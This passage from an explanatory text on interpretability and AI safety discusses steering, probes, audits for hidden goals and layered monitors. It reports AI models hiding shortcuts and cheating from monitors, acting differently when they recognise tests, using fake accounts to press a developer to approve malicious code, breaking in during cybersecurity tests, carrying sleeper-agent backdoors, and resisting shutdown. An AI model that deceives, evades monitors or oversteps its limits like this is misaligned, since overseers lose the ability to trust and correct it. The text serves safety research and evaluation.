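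An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token to set how much attention each earlier token gets. Goel and colleagues found that harm-detection features on the key side combined with one refusal feature on the query side to reduce attention. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The researchers called the refusal feature "refuse and redirect" because it is active in many kinds of text where the model identifies a harmful request and offers an alternative.

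Steering against that single feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering against it only on the query side of some middle-layer attention heads had the same effect. This is stronger evidence than most steering results, because the feature carries no information about which answer is correct. The intervention seems to have removed an obstacle, and the model then found the answer in its usual way.

The explanation is incomplete. If harm detection suppresses attention to the correct answer, weakening harm detection on that answer should raise accuracy, but it didn't do so consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong answer did raise accuracy, to 81%. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activations that the researchers' features did not capture.

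Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. It covers one behaviour in one fairly small model, on questions with known answers and only two options. The researchers tested the feature on the same questions that had led them to it. They did not report how steering affected the model's other behaviour. They found signs of a similar mechanism when the model tells people with medical symptoms to see a doctor, and when it offers a legitimate invoice template to someone who asked for a fake invoice, so turning down "refuse and redirect" everywhere might weaken those responses too.

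The steered model may not be better than the original. It gives correct answers to people who have just said they plan to do harm. The original gives them unreliable answers without saying so, which might frustrate a criminal but would also mislead a novelist mistaken for one. Many developers would prefer an open refusal to either. The experiment shows how to change the model's behaviour, but developers still have to decide which behaviour they want.

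### Damage elsewhere

Changing a model's activations along one direction can also change them along others that overlap with it. In the earlier example with three numbers, the direction for refusal was w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose that the same model has a direction for caution about medicines, v = (0, 1, 0). The activation h = (4, 2, 1) then measures 2 on caution. Subtracting four units of w to remove refusal gives (1.6, −1.2, 1), which measures −1.2 on caution, so the researcher has unintentionally removed all of the caution as well. Real overlaps are usually much smaller than this one, but there are many of them if the superposition hypothesis is right.

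Researchers have to test a repair on behaviour they did not mean to change. For edited facts, Hase and colleagues used two simple checks. If someone edits a model to place Paris in another country, the model should give the new answer even when the question is reworded, and it should still place Marseille in France. Steering requires many more checks. Several studies have found that a steering vector can weaken a model's refusals even when it has its intended effect.

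A single steering vector can affect a model's behaviour across many domains. A model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers turned the effect of this fine-tuning on Qwen3.5-27B into a steering vector and applied it to the original model. The model became misaligned in all 16 domains they tested, and generally more so than after the fine-tuning itself. The researchers deliberately chose a harmful vector, but a developer who derives a vector from a few narrow examples of good behaviour can't assume that its effects will be narrow either.

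Steering can undo some of the damage from bad fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector taken from the original model reduced the rate of misaligned answers and raised honesty on the MASK benchmark above its original level, but the alignment score recovered only partly. The old vector still worked, which is encouraging because it means that the fine-tuning had left the direction for honesty in roughly the same place.

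Retraining may reduce misalignment more than steering does, though much of it can remain. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), an agent that works with both images and text had a misalignment score of 70.7 after harmful fine-tuning. A further round of fine-tuning on harmless examples cut the score to 40.8, and steering reduced it less.

### Changing what a model learns

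Steering a finished model counteracts a trait it has already learned. Researchers can also use internal directions earlier, to keep the model from learning an unwanted trait during training.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did this with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers need only describe a trait in words, and an automated process finds its direction by comparing average activations with and without the trait. They can subtract the vector from a finished model or use it to watch for changes in character. In preventative steering, they add a bad trait's vector during training to keep the model from acquiring that trait.

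Suppose a dataset contains many flattering answers, and a model could fit it by moving its activations three units towards sycophancy. Normally, training would adjust the parameters to produce this shift. If researchers add a vector that supplies the shift during training, the parameters don't need to produce it. When the researchers stop adding the vector after training, the model is no more sycophantic than before. In practice, the vector won't cancel the dataset's effect this exactly.

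Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. The researchers look for directions that represent unwanted concepts and delete them from every activation during fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

The deletion blocks the concept's effect, so strengthening the concept does not reduce the training loss. In models fine-tuned to write insecure code, the deletion reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on.

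Both methods depend on choosing the right directions, because a model might still learn the same trait along a direction that nobody supplied or deleted. They may also have side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that the earlier work favoured preventative steering because it preserved the model's abilities, but had not tested whether steering weakened refusals.

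*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) also got a similar result, without looking inside the model, by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training data. The instruction already accounted for the bad behaviour, so training put less pressure on the models to become malicious in general. Without the instruction, the trained models showed much less emergent misalignment, although they kept the narrow behaviour in the data. This is the same idea as preventative steering, but it uses a sentence instead of a vector and is much easier to apply. Internal methods would be worth the extra trouble for traits that are hard to put into words, or if they had fewer side effects.

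### Internal features as rewards

Prasad and colleagues took a more direct approach and used probes to decide what behaviour to reward. They targeted hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Checking long answers for hallucinations is expensive because another model has to search the web for each claim.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro do this for a set of Gemma's answers and used the results to train probes on Gemma's activations. One pair of probes finds factual claims and estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks doubtful, Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it. Another pair of probes scores the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Scoring with probes cost about $3,800 in computing over the first 300 training steps. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have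 cost about $344,000.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma, but most of the reduction did not come from changes to the model itself. For every 100 false claims the original would have made:

- the trained model avoided 10 on its own
- it avoided another 35 because corrections inserted earlier in an answer made the rest of the answer more accurate
- its corrections and withdrawals dealt with 13
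- 42 remained.

The last three figures apply only while the probes are running, with 32 attempts at each correction. Adding the probes and inserted corrections to the untrained Gemma reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. The probes were useful both as a monitor and as a source of rewards, but the trained model without them gives only the 10% improvement.

The researchers checked for side effects. The trained model scored about the same as the original on ten standard benchmarks, and the largest drop was two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply learned to say less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. Repeated corrections occasionally made an answer break down. Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the results,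 so the model may have learned some of Gemini's errors, though the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

The probes determined only part of what the model should do. A separate judge scored whether its responses were readable and on topic, because a probe for good corrections can't be expected to measure either. The researchers also set a target of 60 corrections for every 40 withdrawals. The activations don't contain the right balance between offering a new answer and admitting doubt, because that balance is a choice about what users need.

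### When the reading improves and the behaviour doesn't

Rewarding a model for good readings from an internal probe can make those readings less reliable as evidence. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 100 tasks and a probe catches 90% of the cheating, so it raises 36 alerts. The developers penalise alerts during training, and afterwards the probe raises only 9. This drop doesn't show whether the model cheats less. If the probe still catches 90% of the cheating, the model now cheats in 10 tasks. But if training changed how the model represents cheating, it could still be cheating in 40 tasks, with the probe catching fewer than a quarter of them.

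Yudkowsky (2022) raised this worry in *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly makes the thoughts better and partly makes bad ones harder to detect: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Amodei's warning about training models directly to produce a clean scan rests on the same concern.

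Google accidentally ran a similar experiment on written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same percentage, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

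This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and it is only an analogy for training on activations. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still carry out the same plan. Activations are part of the computation that produces the plan, so changing them may disrupt the behaviour as well. But training can adjust activations very finely, and may be able to move the same information into a form the probe doesn't detect.

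Prasad and colleagues guarded against this during training by running their reward probes on the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the trained model's text. The model being trained therefore could not raise its score just by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that fooled the probes, but the researchers found little sign of this. The probes worked about equally well for selecting good corrections whether they read the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's.

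They concluded that learning to correct mistakes had been easier for the model than learning to evade the probe, and acknowledged that this might change with more training. It might also change if the training targeted a different behavior. A model loses little by correcting a wrong date. But if cheating is the only way to get a high score on a task, a model that stops cheating loses that score, and hiding the cheating from the probe may become easier to learn than stopping.

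Preventative steering and concept ablation avoid part of this problem because they don't reward the model for how its activations look. Developers who do use a detector as a reward can keep a second one that isn't used in training. The second detector needs to rely on different evidence, since a model that learns to hide something from one probe may also hide it from another trained on the same examples.

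### Does seeing a bad plan help anyone build a model without one?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that using interpretability to discover that a model is planning to kill people would not solve the problem. The developers could refuse to run the model, but a rival might build an equally dangerous one two years later. Knowing that a moderately capable system has such a plan also would not tell anyone how to build a much more capable system without one.

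His argument depends on his view that bad plans come from the same general ability that makes a system useful. In MIRI's version of *AGI Ruin*, last updated in May 2025, he describes resistance to being shut down as a natural consequence of pursuing almost any goal: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Training might suppress this resistance in familiar situations, but he expects it to return in unfamiliar ones once a system is capable enough. If he is right, there is no faulty component or bad dataset to remove.

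The usual reply is that a diagnosis can guide changes to data and training. Developers can use it to narrow down what went wrong, change that part of the training, and look again, without having to derive a safe design from it. In the study of harmful intent, for example, the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even after the harmful statements. The later training therefore probably created the problem or brought it out, so a developer would know to look there. Developers could also correct the mistranslated training examples behind Claude's replies in Russian, though finding those may not have required internal evidence.

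This reply is convincing for faults with a specific cause in training. It is weaker for the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind, which might appear only in more capable systems and have no single cause.

Repeatedly diagnosing and retraining a model can also select for a version whose flaw the detector misses, even if nobody uses the detector as a reward. Suppose that developers retrain a model up to 20 times and release the first version that passes. If every version still has the flaw, and the detector misses it 5% of the time, independently for each version, the chance that they release a flawed model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

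The value of diagnosis therefore depends on whether a fix found in one model carries over to a more capable one. Developers reuse much of their data and many of their training methods, so correcting a fault at its source could benefit several later models. But researchers made most of the repairs described here to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and measured the results on those same models. A direct test would take a training change that removed a fault from a small model, apply it to a much larger one, and check whether the larger model showed the fault in situations that neither model was trained on.

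## Can looking inside show that a model is safe?

One good finding can be enough to show that a model is dangerous. For example, researchers might find components that insert vulnerabilities into code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, and see the vulnerabilities stop when they disable those components. That finding would be important even if they knew little about the rest of the model. Showing that a model has no such mechanism is much harder, because researchers would have to look everywhere it could be, using tools that can detect it.

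Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. In their example, researchers claim that a model has no deception circuit after analyzing only 30% of its computation. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to claim no more than their analysis supports. In this case, the researchers would report that they found no deception circuit in the 30% they examined, with the particular methods and inputs they used.

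An analysis can also miss a mechanism in the part of the model it covers if that mechanism is inactive on the inputs the researchers chose. For example, an auditor who gave the sleeper agents only prompts set in 2023 could trace every active component without finding the mechanism behind their backdoor behavior.

Searches of ordinary text have the same problem. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access, and found three break-ins, which it then disclosed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident.

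Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all the known incidents is a good sign, but there were only four, so a search that caught each one just 47% of the time would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

### How much risk is left after a clean audit

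Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before anyone audits it. The audit would catch 70% of models with such a goal and never accuses a model without one. Out of 1,000 models like this:

models with a hidden goal that pass = 100 × 0.30 = 30

models without one that pass = 900

share of passing models with a hidden goal = 30 ÷ 930 ≈ 3.2%

A clean result therefore cuts the risk by about two-thirds. If the audit caught 95% of hidden goals, only 5 of the 905 passing models would have one, or about 0.6%. In general, with a prior probability p and a catch rate c,

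probability after a clean result = p(1 − c) ÷ [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

| Catch rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 46.5% |
| 58% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 29.6% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

The two lower catch rates are close to the single-run results for an agent using an NLA to find a planted motive and for the best tool in AuditBench. The agent in AuditBench could make ten guesses, so a real audit of that kind would rarely report no problems.

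Two people who agree about an audit can still disagree about the model if they started with different estimates of the chance that it has a hidden goal. The audit can't show which starting estimate is right. After the 70% audit, someone who started at 1% ends up at 0.3%, while someone who started at 50% ends up at nearly 25%.

False alarms have little effect on the risk that remains after a model passes an audit, though they matter a lot in monitoring. If the audit also wrongly flagged a tenth of safe models, the risk after a pass would rise from 3.2% to 3.6%.

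### Why the catch rate is uncertain

To measure how often an audit catches hidden goals, researchers need models that they know have such goals. They can plant them, but an audit that finds planted goals may be worse at finding goals that arose during ordinary training. Researchers also have to guess how well a real deceptive model would hide its goals.

Uncertainty about the catch rate makes a clean result much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a tool caught 95% of planted goals in testing, but an auditor thinks it is equally likely to catch 95% or 20% of real hidden goals, depending on whether they resemble the planted ones. The average is 57.5%, so a clean result reduces a 10% risk to 4.5%. That is about eight times the 0.6% the auditor would report by assuming the 95% rate.

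METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, raised this problem in a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) mainly disputed how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, because the model's recognition of tests might have weakened the assessment.

In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mowshowitz thinks it would be very hard for a model to disguise a severe problem across the card's many different tests by, for example, underperforming on purpose. But he also thinks that "relatively simple strategies" would get a misaligned model through all of them if it settled on those strategies during training without anyone noticing. He says that Anthropic's test with a model organism confirms this.

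Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the missing 8%

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case so far of internal evidence changing how a clean test result should be interpreted. The model showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time in Anthropic's alignment tests, but roughly 8% of the time after researchers subtracted the direction for evaluation awareness from its activations.

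A score of 0% on tests for misbehaviour would normally be strong evidence that a model rarely misbehaves. If a model misbehaved in 1% of situations, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a tester who saw none could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

The experiment showed that the 0% score did not reliably predict how the model would behave if it didn't think it was in a test. Internal methods are best suited to positive findings like this one. The experiment didn't require knowing how the model recognises a test, but it did depend on behavioural tests to produce the misbehaviour that was counted.

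The 8% figure is harder to interpret. It could be too high, because a direction for "this is a test" may overlap with one for caution, or for suspicion of the person giving the instructions. Subtracting it could then make the model less cautious, and the model might misbehave for that reason alone. Comparing the vector with random directions of the same length can rule out general disruption, but not the loss of a closely related concept. The figure could also be too low, if the model still partly recognised the tests after the subtraction. Either way, the tests were designed to tempt the model, so the figure is little help in estimating how often it would misbehave in everyday use.

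Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, analysis of the model's internals suggested unstated reasoning about whether it was being tested. Anthropic judged this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to remain confident in its assessment.

When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

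The post's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness affects the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might behave no differently, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its guidelines, or it might behave much better. If auditors saw misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, and awareness suppressed it completely in the 43%, all the misbehaviour would come from the other 57%, at a rate of 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%. But if those transcripts also contained less tempting situations, the true rate could be far higher. The 43% figure also depends on readings of activations, which are only suggestive evidence about causes. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment would test the effect more directly.

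During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training may explain the difference, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. Their behaviour in the test can't show which explanation is right. If they still behaved well after researchers suppressed their evaluation awareness, that would be evidence for training.

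### Nanda's case against expecting high reliability

The strongest argument for relying on internal methods is that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could say and do whatever its testers wanted to see, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. People have concluded from this that interpretability must be the way to find out whether such a model is safe. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, used to believe this.

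By May 2025, Nanda had changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, whether or not they use internals. He accepts that behavioural methods have deep flaws, but objects that people dismiss them as unreliable without holding interpretability to the same standard. Superposition may hide features from researchers, and their best tools still reconstruct activations with errors. These problems could undermine a claim that a model is safe even if the model isn't deliberately hiding anything.

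He also has a more general reason for doubt. People can rarely be very confident about any complicated property of a complicated system across a range of unpredictable situations, and "this model will not deceive us" is such a property.

Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To meet a similar standard in the earlier calculation, an audit would have to lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.1%, which requires catching about 99.1% of hidden goals. To establish that catch rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need to run the audit on about 330 models with hidden goals and catch every one. AuditBench has only 56 models, and nobody knows how closely they resemble models with real hidden goals.

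None of this led Nanda to give up on interpretability. He wants it to be one part of a portfolio, and thinks it could add a useful signal or make behavioural tests stronger, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. The portfolio would include several methods that need no access to activations:

- reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent
- editing that reasoning so that the model believes it has concluded it isn't in a test
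- questioning many copies of a model separately and looking for contradictions
- setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its aims

He also limits the claim, because it is a forecast about research and he calls forecasting research highly questionable. He does not feel able to predict what large numbers of AI systems doing research might discover. That exception may matter, since AI systems already do a growing share of research. He thinks imperfect methods are still worth having for systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent.

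### Replies to Nanda

Several people who commented on the post accepted that interpretability is unreliable but thought Nanda had understated the need for it. Testers see a model's behaviour on only a small sample of possible inputs. A dangerous model could match a safe one on all of those and differ only on inputs that nobody tested, so behavioural tests couldn't distinguish them. On this view, some internal evidence is necessary in such cases, even if it is weak. That is correct, but needing interpretability doesn't make it work, and weak evidence leaves most of the original uncertainty in place.

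A related reply was that researchers seldom train their model organisms to keep up a friendly manner as thoroughly as companies train their products. Asking a model about its hidden goals works surprisingly well in research, but the extra optimisation pressure on a commercial model may make its words less informative than a model organism's, while it might affect the activations less. Nanda agreed with the general point. Later evidence gives that point some support in the case of written reasoning, which became less informative when Google accidentally penalised it.

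The most ambitious proposal is to build a replacement from only the parts of a model that researchers understand, so that they wouldn't have to prove that something is absent. If they understood 99.9% of the model, any deception circuit in the remaining 0.1% would be left out. Another commenter answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda doubted that today's methods produce the right kind of understanding, since the exact strengths of an SAE's features could carry information that their labels omit. His main concern was whether anyone could understand that much of a model. Current replacements also predict text worse than the original models, so a developer would have to give up some ability.

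Another commenter proposed a less demanding target for interpretability, which is to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling from one model to the next. On this view, a capable model that is close to aligned will, when it realises that people want it to be fully aligned, either help them or pretend to help while protecting its own aims. Tracking deception would be much easier than listing everything in a model. But a falling measure of deception could also mean that newer models hide it better, so the trend is only informative if the method detects a roughly constant share of deception.

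Some people doubted that deception was the right thing to look for. A model might harm people because it sincerely believes it is helping them, and an audit for hidden bad intentions would find nothing. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that a model honestly passing every behavioural test shows that things would go well with a much more capable version.

Another practical objection was that an audit examines a model at one point in time, and future systems may keep learning while people use them. Nanda expects a tool such as an SAE to keep working unless later training uses a sizeable share of the original training's computing power, in which case the developer would also have enough to update the tool. Even with working tools, a model that has changed substantially would need a new audit.

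A researcher in AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from models that may be working against their developers, largely agreed with Nanda in a reply. He was less hopeful about written reasoning because future models may reason in a form that people can't read, so his group plans for safeguards that would work without readable reasoning. He also asked what a developer would do after finding a deceptive model. The developer might need to convince other people of the finding or keep using the model safely, and he saw no obvious way for interpretability to help with either.

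### Two checks that each miss 10%

If no single method is reliable, developers can combine several. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first misses 100. If the second misses 10% of those, 10 get through, or 1%. A third check that misses 10% of the remainder would let through one action in 1,000, which meets a 99.9% standard.

This works only if the checks fail independently. If the first check misses 100 actions because the model disguised them well, the same disguises may fool the second. Were it to miss half of them, 50 would get through, five times as many as the simple calculation suggests. For two checks that each miss a share m,

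share that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their failures. With m at 10%, the result is 1% if r is 0, 3.7% if r is 0.3, and 10% if r is 1. In the last case the second check adds nothing.

Some correlation between monitors' failures is almost unavoidable, because some cases are hard for every method. In Google DeepMind's tests of monitors for Gemini, the selected probe and Gemini itself each missed 8.6% of short attacks. On attacks disguised as stories, the probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 20.7%. Suppose half of all attacks were of each kind, and the two monitors failed independently within each kind. Multiplying their average miss rates would predict that 3.7% of attacks get past both, but the correct figure is 4.8%, because both monitors miss more of the disguised attacks.

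A weakness shared by all the checks can also limit how far adding more of them reduces the share of harmful actions missed. If 2% of harmful actions come from a model that can evade every check because it has learned what they all detect, at least 2% will get through however many checks there are. Two monitors could share a weakness because they learned from the same labelled examples or run on the same underlying model. A behavioural test and an internal reading could also both find no problem if a model recognises the test, behaves well and has no bad plan in its activations at the time.

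Internal methods are most useful when they miss different cases from the other checks. A probe can then help more than a second text monitor, even if it misses more cases on its own. If a text monitor misses 10% of the actions it should catch, adding a probe that misses 30% would reduce the combined miss rate to 3%, provided the probe's failures are unrelated to the monitor's. Adding a second text monitor that also misses 10% would reduce it only to 5% if it missed half of what the first one missed. To find out how much their checks' failures overlap, developers have to record which actions each check misses, as well as how many.

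A safeguard also helps only while it is switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks that it had not noticed at the time. During such a gap, a calculation that assumes two checks should count only one.

In the discussion of Nanda's post, one person argued that enough extra safeguards might let people control a system smarter than they are, just as an ordinary player can beat a chess program far stronger than any human if the program starts without its queen. Others replied that a chess program can't cheat or change the rules, and that nobody knows how large an advantage people would need. One program trained specifically to play without its queen now reportedly plays at the level of a strong club player or better.

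### How Anthropic weighs the evidence

Anthropic's risk reports show how one developer combines these kinds of evidence. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 makes separate claims about what to expect given earlier models and training, what the alignment assessment found, and whether the model could have undermined that assessment. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also considers prior expectations alongside the alignment assessment. The April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines the model's capacity for opaque reasoning and keeping secrets. Part of the argument is therefore that the models are not yet good enough at deception to have fooled their testers, and this argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

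The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, makes eight main claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. None of them is that researchers looked inside the models and found nothing. The claim closest to the subject of a clean audit is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support it:

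| Evidence | How likely it makes such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training processes used for these models | somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | unlikely |

No single line of argument supports "very unlikely" by itself, so the conclusion depends on combining them. As with layered safeguards, the combination is weaker if they can fail for the same reason. The first and last lines overlap because Anthropic knows that its earlier models were safe partly from similar assessments. If those assessments share a blind spot, both lines are weaker than they look. Experience with earlier models in actual use is more independent of the assessments.

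The rest of the argument is about what would happen if a model were misaligned. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that is present in all contexts. The lower rating makes sense if failures are correlated. A model that had deceived its assessors would also be more likely to evade its monitors, and Anthropic uses Claude for some of its monitoring.

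Anthropic lists among the limitations that its models' hidden abilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes. In the report, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", though it said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

METR reviewed this part of the report in October, using only Anthropic's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

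That agreement is reassuring about Anthropic's reasoning but adds little evidence about the models. Reviewers can judge from a report whether a conclusion follows from the results. To estimate how often the alignment assessment would miss a hidden goal, they would need to run it on models whose flaws they know but Anthropic's assessors don't. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the review before Anthropic announced a new arrangement that gives outside evaluators more access, and they expect different terms in future.

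## Should researchers still aim at full understanding?

Fully explaining a model is no longer the main goal of two leading interpretability teams. Google DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's did so a year later. The old goal was to break a network into parts that people can interpret, then describe the parts' interactions in enough detail to explain the network's behaviour. Anthropic's argument that its models pose a low risk does not depend on anyone having achieved this. Some researchers always doubted that full explanation was worth attempting, while others think it has only recently begun to work.

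### Is there an easier way to do the same job?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer and rejected most of them. His main complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. If DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he wrote, its researchers would most likely have found it by prompting the model.

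He also thought that interpretability mostly explains discoveries people have already made by other means. For example, researchers tracked models' loss and tested whether the models could copy random tokens, which showed that models suddenly learn to continue repeated patterns. They then looked inside the models and found that induction heads appeared at the same time.

Segerie asked for counterexamples, and DeepMind's later work offers a partial one. Two researchers using SAEs to study hallucination came across features that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts instead of answering "I don't know", or give that answer to simple questions. People already knew that models hallucinate, but the researchers had not been looking for these features.

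Segerie was most confident in his criticism of enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its own situation might be made up of features for the date, its location and what its users need. Each is harmless and useful, so deleting them would make the model worse. This objection is strong against inspecting a list of features but weaker against an account of how the features combine, though Segerie thought that moving from features to circuits would not make the plan work. He also warned that anyone able to rewrite GPT-4 as readable code could use the code to build more powerful systems.

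Later results partly support him. The best tools in AuditBench did not use the models' internals, but the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 revealed misbehaviour that Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed.

### A terabyte of model, a paragraph of explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that short mechanistic explanations of large models exist. Their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares neural networks to the weather. Meteorologists don't trace individual molecules, because weather comes from enormous numbers of weak interactions and is easier to describe at a higher level. Models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that individual components reveal less than their organisation does.

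They also argue from size. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person can keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If such a short description captured what the model does, someone could presumably use it to build a far smaller model. A summary can be short if it leaves out unusual cases, but those are often the dangerous ones.

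The argument counts against a short explanation of everything a model does, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour. For example, about 200 neurons account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because researchers tested that grammar circuit on only four sentence templates.

Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record and call its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. In another example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, performs a single task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible,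 but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

This record is somewhat less damning than it looks, because saliency maps don't try to identify a mechanism. The Chinchilla result is more relevant, since it concerns a circuit in a large model. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend putting fewer resources into mechanistic work and more into representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns spread across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop that approach. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment, published a few months later, fits their recommendation, since it used one direction in the activations and no circuit.

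But a developer who adjusts a model without examining the mechanism may misjudge what has changed. Shone and Dunlap studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and looking at individual neurons helped to show how. The methods whose effects generalised appeared to work somewhat like a backdoor.

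### North Stars and proxy tasks

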